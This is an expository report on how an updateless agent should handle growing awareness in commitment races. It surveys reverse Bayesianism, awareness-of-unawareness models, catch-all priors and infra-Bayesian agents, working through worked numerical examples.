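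Suppose the buyer knows that the cost might be $1 or $2 but has never thought of $3. She offers to buy 5 units from a $2 supplier for $10, which just covers his costs. A $1 supplier could accept the same contract and make $5, so she must offer him a contract that earns him at least that much. (This example simplifies their model, in which suppliers also earn small amounts from rounding.)

A $3 supplier would lose money on either contract, so he tells her that such costs exist. Suppose she responds by adding a contract for 3 units at $9. A $2 supplier could now make $3 by accepting it, so she must pay him $13 for his 5 units to stop him. For the same reason, a $1 supplier's minimum profit rises from $5 to $8. The cheaper suppliers therefore also want her to know about the $3 supplier.

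Francetich and Schipper prove that if the buyer is unaware only of high costs, every supplier with one of those costs tells her about all of them. When there are three possible costs, the two lower-cost suppliers also tell her. They sell the same quantities as they would have if she had remained unaware, but make more profit.

The buyer in this example is exploitable by Macé and colleagues' definition, though Francetich and Schipper do not discuss that work. A $2 supplier does best by making her aware of $3 suppliers, and she then pays him $3 more for the same goods. Yet by her enlarged prior, the new menu is on average at least as good for her as the old one, because she could still have offered the old one. She overpays the cheaper suppliers to trade with the expensive one, much as Alice gives way to normal predictors to avoid crashing into crazy ones.

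If the buyer is instead unaware only of low costs, no supplier tells her about them. Learning that a supplier's costs could be $1 would make the other suppliers look expensive to her, and a supplier whose costs are $1 earns more while she thinks nobody's costs are that low. So she hears only about possibilities that lead her to pay more. An open-minded agent who relies on her opponents to broaden her awareness could end up with a similarly one-sided prior. This is a further reason to doubt that she would have chosen the same policy if she had been fully aware from the start.

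A supplier can sometimes lose by telling a buyer about high costs if she considers why he is telling her. Francetich and Schipper describe a buyer who knows of four possible costs, from 0.99 to 3.99 per unit, but not of a fifth, 4.99. The supplier with the lowest cost earns 278.98 if he says nothing. If he mentions the fifth cost, she may infer that only the two kinds of supplier with the highest costs would have mentioned it, and write contracts only for them. His best option is then to accept one of those contracts and earn 277.92, so he may prefer to stay silent.

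The buyer allows for such inferences when she revises her beliefs. She keeps the relative probabilities of the costs she already knew about, a rule called reverse Bayesianism, but only among costs she has not ruled out based on the supplier's motives. An EA-OMU agent cannot use the disclosure as evidence in this way, and must instead allow for an opponent's motives when she compares policies from time 0.

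### Profiting from silence

In the procurement model, the supplier knows more than the buyer who writes the contracts. In other models, the party who writes the contract knows more. For example, in a 2012 model by Filiz-Ozbay, which Francetich and Schipper summarize, an insurer knows of risks that the customer has never thought of, and gains by mentioning some in the contract and leaving out others.

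Li and Schipper (2024), in *Raising Bidders’ Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, study a seller who can make bidders aware of features of the object before an auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and everyone pays a fee to enter. Each bidder values the object by adding up what its features are worth to him, leaving out any he is unaware of. He may therefore misjudge his chance of winning and the price he would pay. Li and Schipper find that the best entry fees let the seller profit from these mistakes. For example, a bidder who overestimates his chance of winning will pay too much to enter.

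A bidder can also gain by keeping a rival unaware. Pram and Schipper give an example in which the first bidder values an object at 2. The second would value it at 3 if she knew everything about it, but she has overlooked something and values it at 1. Each bids what they think the object is worth, so the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he told her what she had missed, she would bid 3 and win, and he would gain nothing. He therefore has no reason to tell her, and he gets the object even though she would value it more if she were fully aware.

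### Paying people to raise awareness

Pram and Schipper design a mechanism that rewards people for speaking up. Each participant reports to a mediator, who tells the whole group every item mentioned in any report. Participants must then expand their reports to cover the new items, and this repeats until nobody has anything to add. For example, one contractor might list items a and b at costs of 23 and 41, and a rival might list b and c at 38 and 29. After the announcement, the first contractor must also give a cost for c. If it is 15, his total rises from 64 to 79.

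The mediator then chooses the outcome with the highest total value according to the final reports. As in a standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant's payment depends on what the outcome is worth to the others, so nobody gains by misreporting costs or values. Pram and Schipper add a bonus for a participant who is the first to report everything the group ends up aware of, provided nobody else reports it at the same time. The bonus covers the most he could lose by raising awareness, and the other participants split it equally. In the auction above, the first bidder loses 1 by speaking up, so his bonus must be at least 1, and the second bidder pays it.

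They prove that at every stage, reporting truthfully is best for each participant whatever the others do, judging by the consequences she can foresee at that stage. The mediator can therefore use everything the participants collectively know to choose the most valuable outcome, without having been aware of it all beforehand.

However, a participant who was happy to join may regret it later, when she has to help pay someone for pointing out what she had missed. If she suspects from the start that she is unaware of something, she may refuse to join. In Pram and Schipper's procurement version, sellers avoid this problem because the buyer pays the bonus.

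The mechanism would be hard to apply to a commitment race. It needs a mediator who can collect payments and whom the participants trust to choose the most valuable outcome, and rivals hurrying to commit before each other have not agreed to one. It also addresses a different problem. The bonus is for people who would otherwise stay silent, but a normal predictor facing an open-minded Alice already wants her to know about crazy predictors.

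## What prior should the agent use once its awareness has grown?

Open-minded Alice dares if her reconstructed prior assigns crazy predictors a probability below 10% and swerves if it assigns them more, but the definition of EA-OMU doesn't determine that probability. Macé and colleagues' model takes a theory of how to set priors as an input. They leave open which principles the agent should use, and even what it means to say that she "should have" assigned a certain prior. They are drawn to the idea that she has principles that yield a prior for any awareness state, and that she applies them again after each discovery. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such principles, which conflict in Alice's case.

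### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø defended in 2013. It requires an agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the hypotheses she already had. Suppose she gives one hypothesis 3/4 and a rival hypothesis 1/4, and then thinks of a third, to which she gives 0.2. The old two must share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 1, so they get 0.6 and 0.2. In symbols, for any incompatible A and B that both had positive probability,

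P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the old prior and P⁺ the new one. The tenant who moved from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when she thought of a sale broke this rule. If she gave the sale 0.2, she should have given the other two possibilities 0.48 and 0.32.

The rule is the reverse of conditionalization. If the agent with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 learned that the third hypothesis was false, conditionalizing would take her back to 3/4 and 1/4. Steele and Stefánsson attribute the rule's appeal to the same conservatism that makes conditionalization attractive. Evidence should change an agent's beliefs only as far as it bears on them, and merely thinking of a new hypothesis seems to give her no reason to change the relative probabilities she gives the old ones.

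Richard Bradley applied the idea to both kinds of awareness growth in his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) explains Bradley's version using his example of tomorrow's weather. Someone who gives "cold and cloudy" a probability of 0.2 and then thinks of humidity must divide that 0.2 between "cold, cloudy and humid" and "cold, cloudy and dry". If she instead thinks of mist, as a further alternative to cloud, rain, snow and sun, her old probabilities may shrink to make room for it, but their ratios must stay the same, so if cold rain was four times as probable as cold snow, it must remain so.

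### Discoveries that change the comparison

Sometimes the new idea affects how likely the old hypotheses are relative to each other. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. This gives what he saw an innocent explanation, so he reasonably lowers the probability of an affair relative to that of friendship.

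The same thing can happen when an agent divides her old possibilities more finely. A filmgoer knows that her local cinema is showing a film in French or German, and wonders whether it is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. She now considers a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before.

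Alice's licensing test is another such discovery. It lowers her probability for crazy drivers from 20% to 5%, so the ratio of crazy to normal drivers falls from 1:4 to 1:19. Reverse Bayesianism would require the ratio to stay the same, so she would have to keep the 20% and swerve.

Steele and Stefánsson consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, under which the agent should keep her old probabilities only conditional on things being as she used to suppose. This handles the case of nineteenth-century physicists who had never thought of special relativity. Once Einstein drew their attention to the theory, they could change their minds about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, while keeping their old probabilities for the two answers conditional on Newton being right. But the weaker rule doesn't help the filmgoer. Her new distinction is compatible with everything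 she used to suppose, so the rule requires her to keep all her old probabilities.

Mahtani's two examples are a stronger objection, because they have the same structure but call for different answers. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that her friend Bob shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and assigns probability 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also assigns 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

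If every ratio stays fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets zero. Limiting the rule to incompatible hypotheses gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" cover every case, so they stay at 0.5 each, and Bob must still be as probable as the landlord, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. A sensible guest would keep the landlord and Bob equally probable but lower both, perhaps to 0.4, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6.

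In the second example, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed. She believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she copied the guest, she would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, and so expect a fair coin to favour tails. She should instead leave heads at 0.5 and divide the other 0.5, perhaps into 0.3 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge.

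This also violates Awareness Rigidity. Given "heads or lion", which is all she used to think possible, the lion should still have probability 0.5, but it now has 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Since the two examples start with the same numbers and have the same logical form, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism will give the right answer in both.

She thinks the difference lies in attitudes the agent already had towards possibilities they weren't consciously considering. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the same cosy flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so something else in their minds must explain the difference.

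This suggests that Alice's reconstructed prior is the one she would have revealed at time 0 if offered a bet on crazy predictors. The suggestion gives "should have assigned" a definite meaning, but perhaps the wrong one, since she might have bet foolishly. Mahtani also doesn't try to extend her account to radically new concepts.

Knowledge of how outcomes come about would also explain the two verdicts. A fair toss makes heads and tails equally likely no matter how many designs the mint has used, while each extra resident is another person who might be in the shower. Alice can reason the same way if she knows something about where predictors come from.

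### Are the old hypotheses still the same?

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the man has thought of a party, so he has no old ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with little to apply to. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws on Mahtani's cases to distinguish a change in an agent's awareness from the extension of her beliefs to what she has become aware of. He argues that we need a theory of the change in awareness before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism.

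*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) shows how to compare propositions across awareness states. It treats two people, or one person's earlier and later selves, as speakers of different languages. In its example, one speaker describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the other in steps of ¥100 (worth $15). "Between ¥500 and ¥700" means between $75 and $105, which the first speaker cannot say exactly. The closest narrower statement she can make is "between $80 and $100", and the closest broader one is "between $70 and $110". The original statement therefore has a range of probabilities for her, from that of the narrower statement to that of the broader one.

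If Alice only adds distinctions to her old ones, her new language can express every old proposition exactly. If she replaces her old categories, it may not. Suppose she used to sort drivers into "cautious" and "reckless" and now sorts them by how they respond to a threat. If her old estimate of reckless drivers translates into a range from 5% to 15%, the range spans her 10% threshold and doesn't settle what she should do.

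### How much does rationality require?

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, doubts that any strict rule links the old prior to the new one. He imagines giving probability 1/3 to each of the hypotheses that his friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Having no information about how common any of the four positions is, he moves to 1/4 for each. Jan is now twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, which violates reverse Bayesianism. Pettigrew defends the change by asking what priors he would have set had he known of all four positions from the outset, which is almost the same question that an agent with open-minded priors asks.

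Philosophers have several arguments for conditionalizing on new evidence, and Pettigrew tests whether they also work when awareness grows. One of them shows that an agent maximizes her expected utility, calculated with her present prior, by planning to conditionalize. To calculate a plan's expected utility, she has to know what evidence she would receive in each possible world. But her present possible worlds don't specify which new ideas will occur to her, so she can't calculate the expected utility of a plan for revising her prior. When adapted to awareness growth, the argument therefore permits any new prior.

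Someone else could do the calculation for her, using an extension of her old prior that covers the new ideas. The argument then supports Conservatism, the rule that she should keep every probability she had already assigned. Pettigrew objects that the argument assumes the old prior is the right standpoint for judging the new one, which is what is in dispute.

Another argument shows that some plans expose an agent to a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. To avoid this, her present prior must be a weighted average of the priors she might later adopt. Suppose she gives "Jan is on the left" a probability of 1/2. She might plan to lower this to 5/12 if she thinks of dividing the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of dividing the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither revision makes sense, but the requirement allows both because they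 average to 1/2. An agent can nearly always offset one strange revision with another that she never has to carry out.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, adopt a similar requirement for agents who examine their options more closely before acting. For example, an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange might realize that they can divide it in different ways, since one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni require only that the agent not expect in advance to revise the probability of "we divide the orange" in a particular direction. Strict reverse Bayesianism would require that probability to stay the same after the realization. Alice could meet London and Mohseni's requirement and still not know what probability to give crazy predictors once she has thought of them.

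Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence. If he is right, EA-OMU may often fail to recommend a single action. If both 2% and 50% are reasonable priors for crazy predictors, Alice can defend either daring or swerving.

Some philosophers think that a body of evidence always determines a unique rational set of probabilities. As Pettigrew notes, they don't need a rule for moving from the old prior to the new one, because they can work out the right probabilities for the larger awareness state directly. An ur-prior, which represents what an agent ought to believe before she has any evidence, fits this view well. Meacham prefers something like an ur-prior as the starting point for his cohesive decision theory. If an ur-prior covers every proposition, including those that Alice hasn't conceived of, then thinking of crazy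 predictors doesn't change it but lets her consult more of it. Under EA-OMU, she would condition it on what she knew at time 0 and use the result to choose her policy.

This would give "the prior she should have held" a precise meaning, but Alice would still need principles for working out what the ur-prior is. She also can't assume that her old prior equals the ur-prior conditional on her old list of possibilities, because that assumption leads back to Awareness Rigidity, which gives the wrong answer about the coin.

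### Which rules make Alice swerve?

Reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses, but it doesn't determine how much probability a new one gets. It therefore doesn't settle how probable Alice should consider crazy predictors when she discovers them. She had thought of only one type of predictor, so she doesn't even have a ratio to preserve.

The rule can settle her choice after other discoveries. Suppose she assigns 8% probability to crazy predictors and 92% to normal ones, and then thinks of timid predictors, which always swerve. Against a timid predictor she gets 0 whether or not she would have yielded to a dare, so her choice between those policies depends only on the ratio of crazy predictors to normal ones. If she keeps that ratio, she still dares, no matter how common she thinks timid predictors are.

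Conservatism is stricter and requires Alice to give crazy predictors zero probability, because her old model ruled out a predictor that would dare against her plan. She can become aware of them but can never raise their probability above zero, so she dares. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, because such growth consists in learning to discern possibilities more finely. This would help Alice only if her old prior had contained something from which to separate crazy predictors, such as a catch-all hypothesis with its own positive probability.

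The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to hypotheses when the agent has no reason to favour any of them. In an example that Macé and colleagues call unrealistic, Alice uses it to give the normal and crazy types probability 1/2 each, so she swerves.

If Alice applies indifference, her prior depends on how she divides predictors into types. If she distinguishes ten normal types and one crazy type, the crazy type gets probability 1/11 and she dares. If she instead treats normal predictors as one type but separates crazy predictors into those that dare by temperament, by mistake, and out of a commitment to fairness, the crazy types together get 3/4. Pettigrew observes that a political movement may gain by having people treat its position as one of the main categories. A rival could likewise gain by teaching Alice about several types of crazy predictor.

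Another traditional principle gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One version halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. "Dare whatever Alice does" is probably shorter than "work out Alice's policy and make the best response to it". If it is shorter by one digit, crazy predictors get 2/3 of the weight and Alice swerves. But simplicity might favour normal predictors if she has to describe the process that produces her opponents, not just their behaviour. Macé and colleagues add that a general procedure of this kind would often be impossible to compute, though it might be a useful starting point.

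Alice could instead estimate how many crazy predictors there are from how opponents come about, an approach Macé and colleagues consider slightly more realistic. She would ask what processes shape the reasoning of potential opponents, how likely each process is, and what mixture of strategies it would produce. For instance, evolution might sometimes favour a taste for crashing. Suppose she thinks that a tenth of predictors come from environments where blind daring pays, and that a fifth of those have acquired the habit. Crazy predictors then get 2%. Daring is worth −0.2 and swerving −1, so she dares. The five approaches compare as follows:

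| Rule | Probability of a crazy predictor | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | 0 | dares |
| Estimate from origins | 2% | dares |
| Indifference between two types | 50% | swerves |
| Simplicity, if "crazy" is one digit shorter | 67% | swerves |
| Reverse Bayesianism | not fixed | not settled |

The estimate from origins is the most defensible when Alice knows enough to make it, because it uses the kind of information that distinguishes the coin from the shower. But it is sensitive to her assumptions: if six in ten predictors came from environments that reward blind daring, the same calculation would give 12% and she would swerve.

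When Alice knows little about origins, she can use her record of past surprises to set a probability. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) studies rules for predicting whether the next object an agent meets will be of a new kind. The oldest rule, from Augustus De Morgan, gives a new kind a probability of 1/(T + 1) after T observations. Each known kind gets the number of times it has appeared, divided by T + 1. If Alice has met four predictors, three of one type and one of another, the known types get 3/5 and 1/5 and a new type gets 1/5. When a new type turns up, the old two keep their ratio of 3 to 1.

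Schipper shows that De Morgan's rule and two generalizations of it satisfy reverse Bayesianism, while a rule that Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 does not. If Alice had met at least ten predictors before time 0, all of them normal, De Morgan's rule would assign a probability below 10% to her meeting any new type, which is a reason to dare when she discovers crazy ones. But the rule assumes that the next predictor comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which may not be true of a rival with something new to gain from her.

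### Separating the discovery from the evidence

EA-OMU requires Alice to take account of crazy predictors but not of the move that revealed them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) makes this separation explicit in a rule for updateful agents. In its example, a patient assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three diseases, A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, and that his test results rule out the second. The patient first extends his prior to cover the two variants, perhaps by giving each 1/8. He then conditionalizes on not having the second variant, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C. An agent following EA-OMU would stop after the extension and choose her policy using the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

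Piermont's rule doesn't determine how the patient should divide C's probability. If the evidence cuts across all the agent's old distinctions, her old prior places almost no limits on what she may believe afterwards. The rule also requires the extended prior to agree with the old one wherever the old one applied, so it would assign crazy predictors zero probability at that stage, as Conservatism does. Alice can separate the two steps as Piermont's rule does, but she needs a more liberal way to extend her prior.

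Awareness growth is harder to separate from learning when no evidence arrives. Some defenders of reverse Bayesianism might say that the man who hears about the surprise party keeps his old ratios when he thinks of it, then changes them in a further act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this further step would be odd, since nothing prompts it. In a separate article, they argue that awareness growth blurs the boundary between an agent's old commitments and her new ones.

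An updateful agent can ignore this dispute, because she acts on the same final beliefs however we describe the steps. For an updateless agent, the dispute can affect which action is right. For example, when Alice thinks of the licensing test, her probability drops from 20% to 5%. If the drop is part of becoming aware, it belongs in her reconstructed prior, so she uses 5% and dares. If it is something she has learned since time 0, she must leave it out, so she uses 20% and swerves.

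One reasonable way to draw the line is by what Alice knew at time 0. If she already knew that drivers have to pass a test and just didn't think of it, her prior should have reflected the test, so she should use the 5%. But if a passenger tells her about a test she had never heard of, her reconstructed prior should cover both the possibility that there is a test and the possibility that there isn't. If each deserved a probability of 1/2 at time 0, she should have given crazy drivers a probability of (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 12.5%, so she swerves.

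The same question arises for Bob's guest. Mahtani notes that something in the singer's tone might both make the guest think of another tenant and raise the probability that one is singing. An updateless guest should keep the idea but ignore the evidence in the tone, by asking how likely another tenant would have seemed if she had thought of one in silence. Mahtani treats changes of mind without new evidence as a general challenge for Bayesians, because people often change their probabilities just by thinking and do not seem irrational.

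### Discovering better principles

An agent may also discover that she has been setting her priors badly. Macé and colleagues worry that an early AGI's priors could be arbitrary, or could follow from principles it would reject on reflection. They think such an agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments when it finds better principles, and they want to extend their framework to allow this.

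The present definition leaves a gap because it has the agent revise her prior only when her awareness grows. Suppose Alice knows about both types of predictor and both ways of setting priors. She has been using indifference, so she plans to swerve. On reflection, she decides that she should estimate from origins instead, which would give crazy predictors a probability of 2%. If she was already aware of every relevant proposition, the definition does not have her change her plan. But if she then thinks of some unrelated possibility, such as a new kind of weather, she must reset her whole prior using the method she now favors, and she plans to dare. It would be strange for her plan to depend on whether she had an unrelated thought about the weather.

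If the definition instead had her reconsider whenever she changed her principles, opponents would have another way to influence her. A normal predictor would gain by persuading an Alice who estimates from origins to adopt indifference, because she would then swerve. It could do this without mentioning any new type of predictor, so she could be exploited even if her awareness never grew.

Alice may also be unsure which principle is right. She could then average their results, much as Meacham's second version of cohesive decision theory averages over what an agent's initial probabilities might have been. If she gives indifference a weight of w and the estimate from origins the rest, her probability for crazy predictors is 0.5w + 0.02(1 − w), which exceeds 10% when w is above 1/6. An Alice who is 80% confident in the estimate from origins should therefore still swerve, although she would dare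 if she used that estimate alone. Averaging requires weights for the principles themselves, and Macé and colleagues are not sure that there are any reasonable principles left to discover.

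## Can an agent plan for possibilities it cannot name?

In the earlier examples, Alice commits as though her list of opponents were complete. A wiser Alice would suspect that it isn't. She can't plan a response to an opponent she has never thought of, but she can ask how likely such opponents are and how badly her plan might do against one.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

One reader argued, against Macé and colleagues, that an agent who distrusts her model doesn't need a new theory of commitment. The reader said she should be more cautious, which just means using different probabilities. The reader added that the agent can't expect new information to raise her estimate of how likely crazy opponents are, because if she expected that, she should have raised it already.

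A catch-all hypothesis is the simplest way to build in this caution. In the following example, which is original to this report, Alice knows only of normal predictors. She gives a probability of k to "an opponent I have not thought of" and thinks that daring against one would end in a crash with probability r. With the usual payoffs, her options are worth:

- Commit to dare: −10kr
- Swerve whenever the predictor dares: −1

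She should therefore commit to dare only if 10kr is below 1. If k is 20% and r is 30%, daring is worth −0.6 and she commits. If r is 60%, daring is worth −1.2 and she doesn't. An agent without a catch-all has a k of zero, so she always commits. (The value of −1 assumes that every opponent would dare against someone who yields. If some unknown opponents would swerve for anyone, yielding costs less, and Alice should be a little more reluctant to dare.)

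Macé and colleagues agree that Alice should have a catch-all and that it could prevent some rash commitments, but they reply that it doesn't settle whether she should keep her commitment once she thinks of crazy predictors in particular. They also see no conflict with the rule about expected changes of mind, because Alice may expect her awareness to grow without expecting this to favour one policy over another.

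More numbers show why the catch-all doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that k is 12% and r is 1/2, so daring is worth −0.6 and Alice commits. The predictor dares, and she thinks of crazy predictors, which are certain to crash into her if she dares. She must now decide how much of the 12% belonged to them. If they should have had a probability of c, and the rest of the catch-all keeps its crash rate of 1/2, daring was worth

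−10 × (c + (0.12 − c)/2) = −0.6 − 5c.

This is worse than swerving if c is above 8%, but her catch-all didn't include a value for c. She could instead keep her overall 6% estimate for a crash and lower her estimate for the remaining unknown opponents to compensate. She would then keep daring after any discovery that fits within the 6%. But she chose that figure without knowing what it covered, so she has little reason to keep it now.

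A related proposal concerns when to stop thinking. It treats unawareness as unfinished computation, and uses the past movement of an estimate to predict how far it will still move. Suppose Alice thinks that daring is better than swerving by v, and doesn't expect further thought to push this figure in either direction. Let R be the expected squared distance between her present estimate and the one she would reach after unlimited thought. Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that she would end up reversing her ranking:

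P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v is 0.4 and R is 0.04, the probability is at most 20%. If R is 0.16, it could be as high as 50%, and she has more reason to keep thinking. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar heuristic and searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing.

R is hard to estimate. The proposal assumes that the considerations an agent finds most important tend to occur to her early, so a run of small changes suggests that few large ones remain. DiGiovanni, writing about altruistic choices, is more pessimistic and takes past reversals as evidence that more will come. The assumption is especially doubtful in a commitment race, because a rival can wait until it suits him to reveal the idea that would change Alice's mind.

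### Models of an agent who expects surprises

Economists have built the catch-all into formal theories of choice. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø describe a state of the world by the outcome of each available action. For example, a sailor can go near an island or avoid it, and either route may bring him home early or late. This gives four states. If he adds a third outcome, "something I cannot describe", he has nine states, and in five of them at least one route leads to the unknown. He can then assign probabilities to these states and a utility to the indescribable outcome, and maximize expected utility as usual.

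The sailor therefore needs a settled attitude towards something he knows almost nothing about. If he dreads it, he will avoid routes that might lead to it, and if he is curious, he may seek them out.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies the idea to mistakes about cause and effect. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras to reduce the number of snakes. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, and many escape. The governor had expected a payoff of −1 from the bounty and −2 from doing nothing, but the bounty gives him −5.

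In their basic model, an agent never doubts her current beliefs, even if surprises have repeatedly forced her to abandon earlier ones. They then describe an "introspectively unaware" agent, who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete. She gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something her beliefs cannot explain, and she has a single value v* for being surprised in this way. The action is worth

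ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its value according to her present beliefs)

and she revises ξ as she gains experience. Suppose the governor looks only one period ahead, expects no surprises if he does nothing, and sets v* at −5. The bounty is then worth −1 − 4ξ, so he should not offer it if he thinks the chance of a surprise is above 25%. He can reach this conclusion without thinking of cobra farms.

The same formula can favour experiments. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members pray before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. Since they never miss a prayer, they never see evidence against the belief. An agent in their position might skip a prayer if she valued surprises highly enough, though Halpern and colleagues note that surprises appeal to her only when the options she understands are poor.

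Alice would need to adapt this model. It uses the same v* for every action, but a surprise is much more dangerous to her when she dares than when she swerves. It also has no opponents who can decide whether to surprise her, since Halpern and colleagues leave games to future work.

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) objects to models, such as Karni and Vierø's, that begin with a space of all conceivable states. An agent may know that she is unaware of something and still be unable to construct such a space. Hammond instead starts with a small decision tree and lets it grow, a process he calls enlivenment.

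The main example is the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Sailors who don't know about the Sirens think they are choosing between a short route past an island and a long one around it. Once they hear the singing, they discover another choice, to sail on or to stay and die, and none of them has the willpower to leave. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus, and her advice adds branches to his decision tree. His crew can block their ears with wax, and he can listen safely if they tie him to the mast.

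An agent who suspects that her tree may grow at some point adds an "enlivenment node" there. With probability η, she moves from this node into a new part of the tree, and otherwise she continues along the old one. She can't fully describe the new part, so she cuts it short and assigns the point where it stops her estimate of what reaching it would be worth. She then works backwards through the tree as usual. For example, if Alice thinks daring has a 10% chance of leading somewhere unforeseen, which she values at −6, and is worth 0 otherwise, she values daring at −0.6. This is the same calculation as for the catch-all, with η in place of k and her estimate in place of −10r.

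A single number may be easier to estimate than a list of possibilities. In another of Hammond's examples, an investor must decide how much to save for a later period when there may be new goods to buy. She has to estimate how useful her savings will be, but she doesn't have to name the goods. She assumes that her preferences will keep the same general mathematical form. Chess programs likewise assign values to positions whose consequences they can't fully calculate. Some play out many partly random games from a position and average the results.

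But a chess program knows the rules and can play as many practice games as its hardware allows, whereas Alice can't simulate opponents she can't conceive of. At best, she can look at how badly similar commitments turned out when something unforeseen happened. Hammond accepts that an agent can't prepare for growth in her tree without at least a minimal model of it.

### Using more than one prior

If any single probability for the unknown seems arbitrary to an agent, she could use several priors at once. In *Ambiguity and Awareness* (2021), Simon Grant, Ani Guerdjikova and John Quiggin explain how limited awareness might produce them. The probabilities of events she can conceive of may depend on facts she can't, so she has a set of priors instead of one. The set generally shrinks as her awareness grows, and it would contain only one prior if she were fully aware.

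For example, before Alice thinks of a licensing test, she can't explain why the share of crazy drivers might be 5% or 20%, but she might keep both estimates. Daring is better if the share is 5%, and swerving is better if it is 20%. If she then thinks of the test and decides she should have given it a probability of 1/2 at time 0, she is left with a single estimate of 12.5%.

Alice also needs a rule for choosing when her priors disagree. The most cautious rule evaluates each policy by the prior under which it does worst, so she swerves while she has both estimates. If she later realizes that she already knew about the test and had overlooked it, only the 5% estimate remains and she dares. Becoming aware of more can therefore make a cautious agent bolder. The method protects her only if her set of priors includes a roughly correct one, and she has to choose the set before she knows what she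 has missed.

### Planning for the worst case

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, which extends this worst-case rule into a general theory of learning and choice. It separates ordinary uncertainty, where an agent can reasonably assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where she has no basis for assigning them. She averages over the first and assumes the worst about the second.

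The theory also has something in common with updatelessness. Each hypothesis combines a weighted probability distribution over possible histories with a fixed amount called an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, ordinary conditioning discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value she expected from them to the offset. She does this to keep her later choices consistent with her earlier plans.

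In the counterfactual mugging, for instance, the policy of paying when the coin lands heads gets 0.5 × −$100 = −$50 from the heads branch. The offset preserves 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 from the tails branch, so the policy is still worth $450 before a final rescaling, which doesn't affect the comparison with refusing.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind for simple decision problems. They tested it mainly on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options ("arms") that pay out with unknown probabilities. Given a single hypothesis with ordinary uncertainty, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

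In one experiment, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism could change these probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. The agent's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall compared with the best possible policy, was lower than that of Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. However, Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose the second arm.

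This experiment comes closest to planning for something the agent cannot name. The agent knew the limits of what the mechanism could do, so it didn't need to imagine the mechanism itself. But planning this way meant it could not learn from its results. Even if the first arm had given higher rewards for a long time, the agent would have stayed with the second, in case the pattern was a trick.

Another test used Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent correctly took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two when it was below. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to discover.

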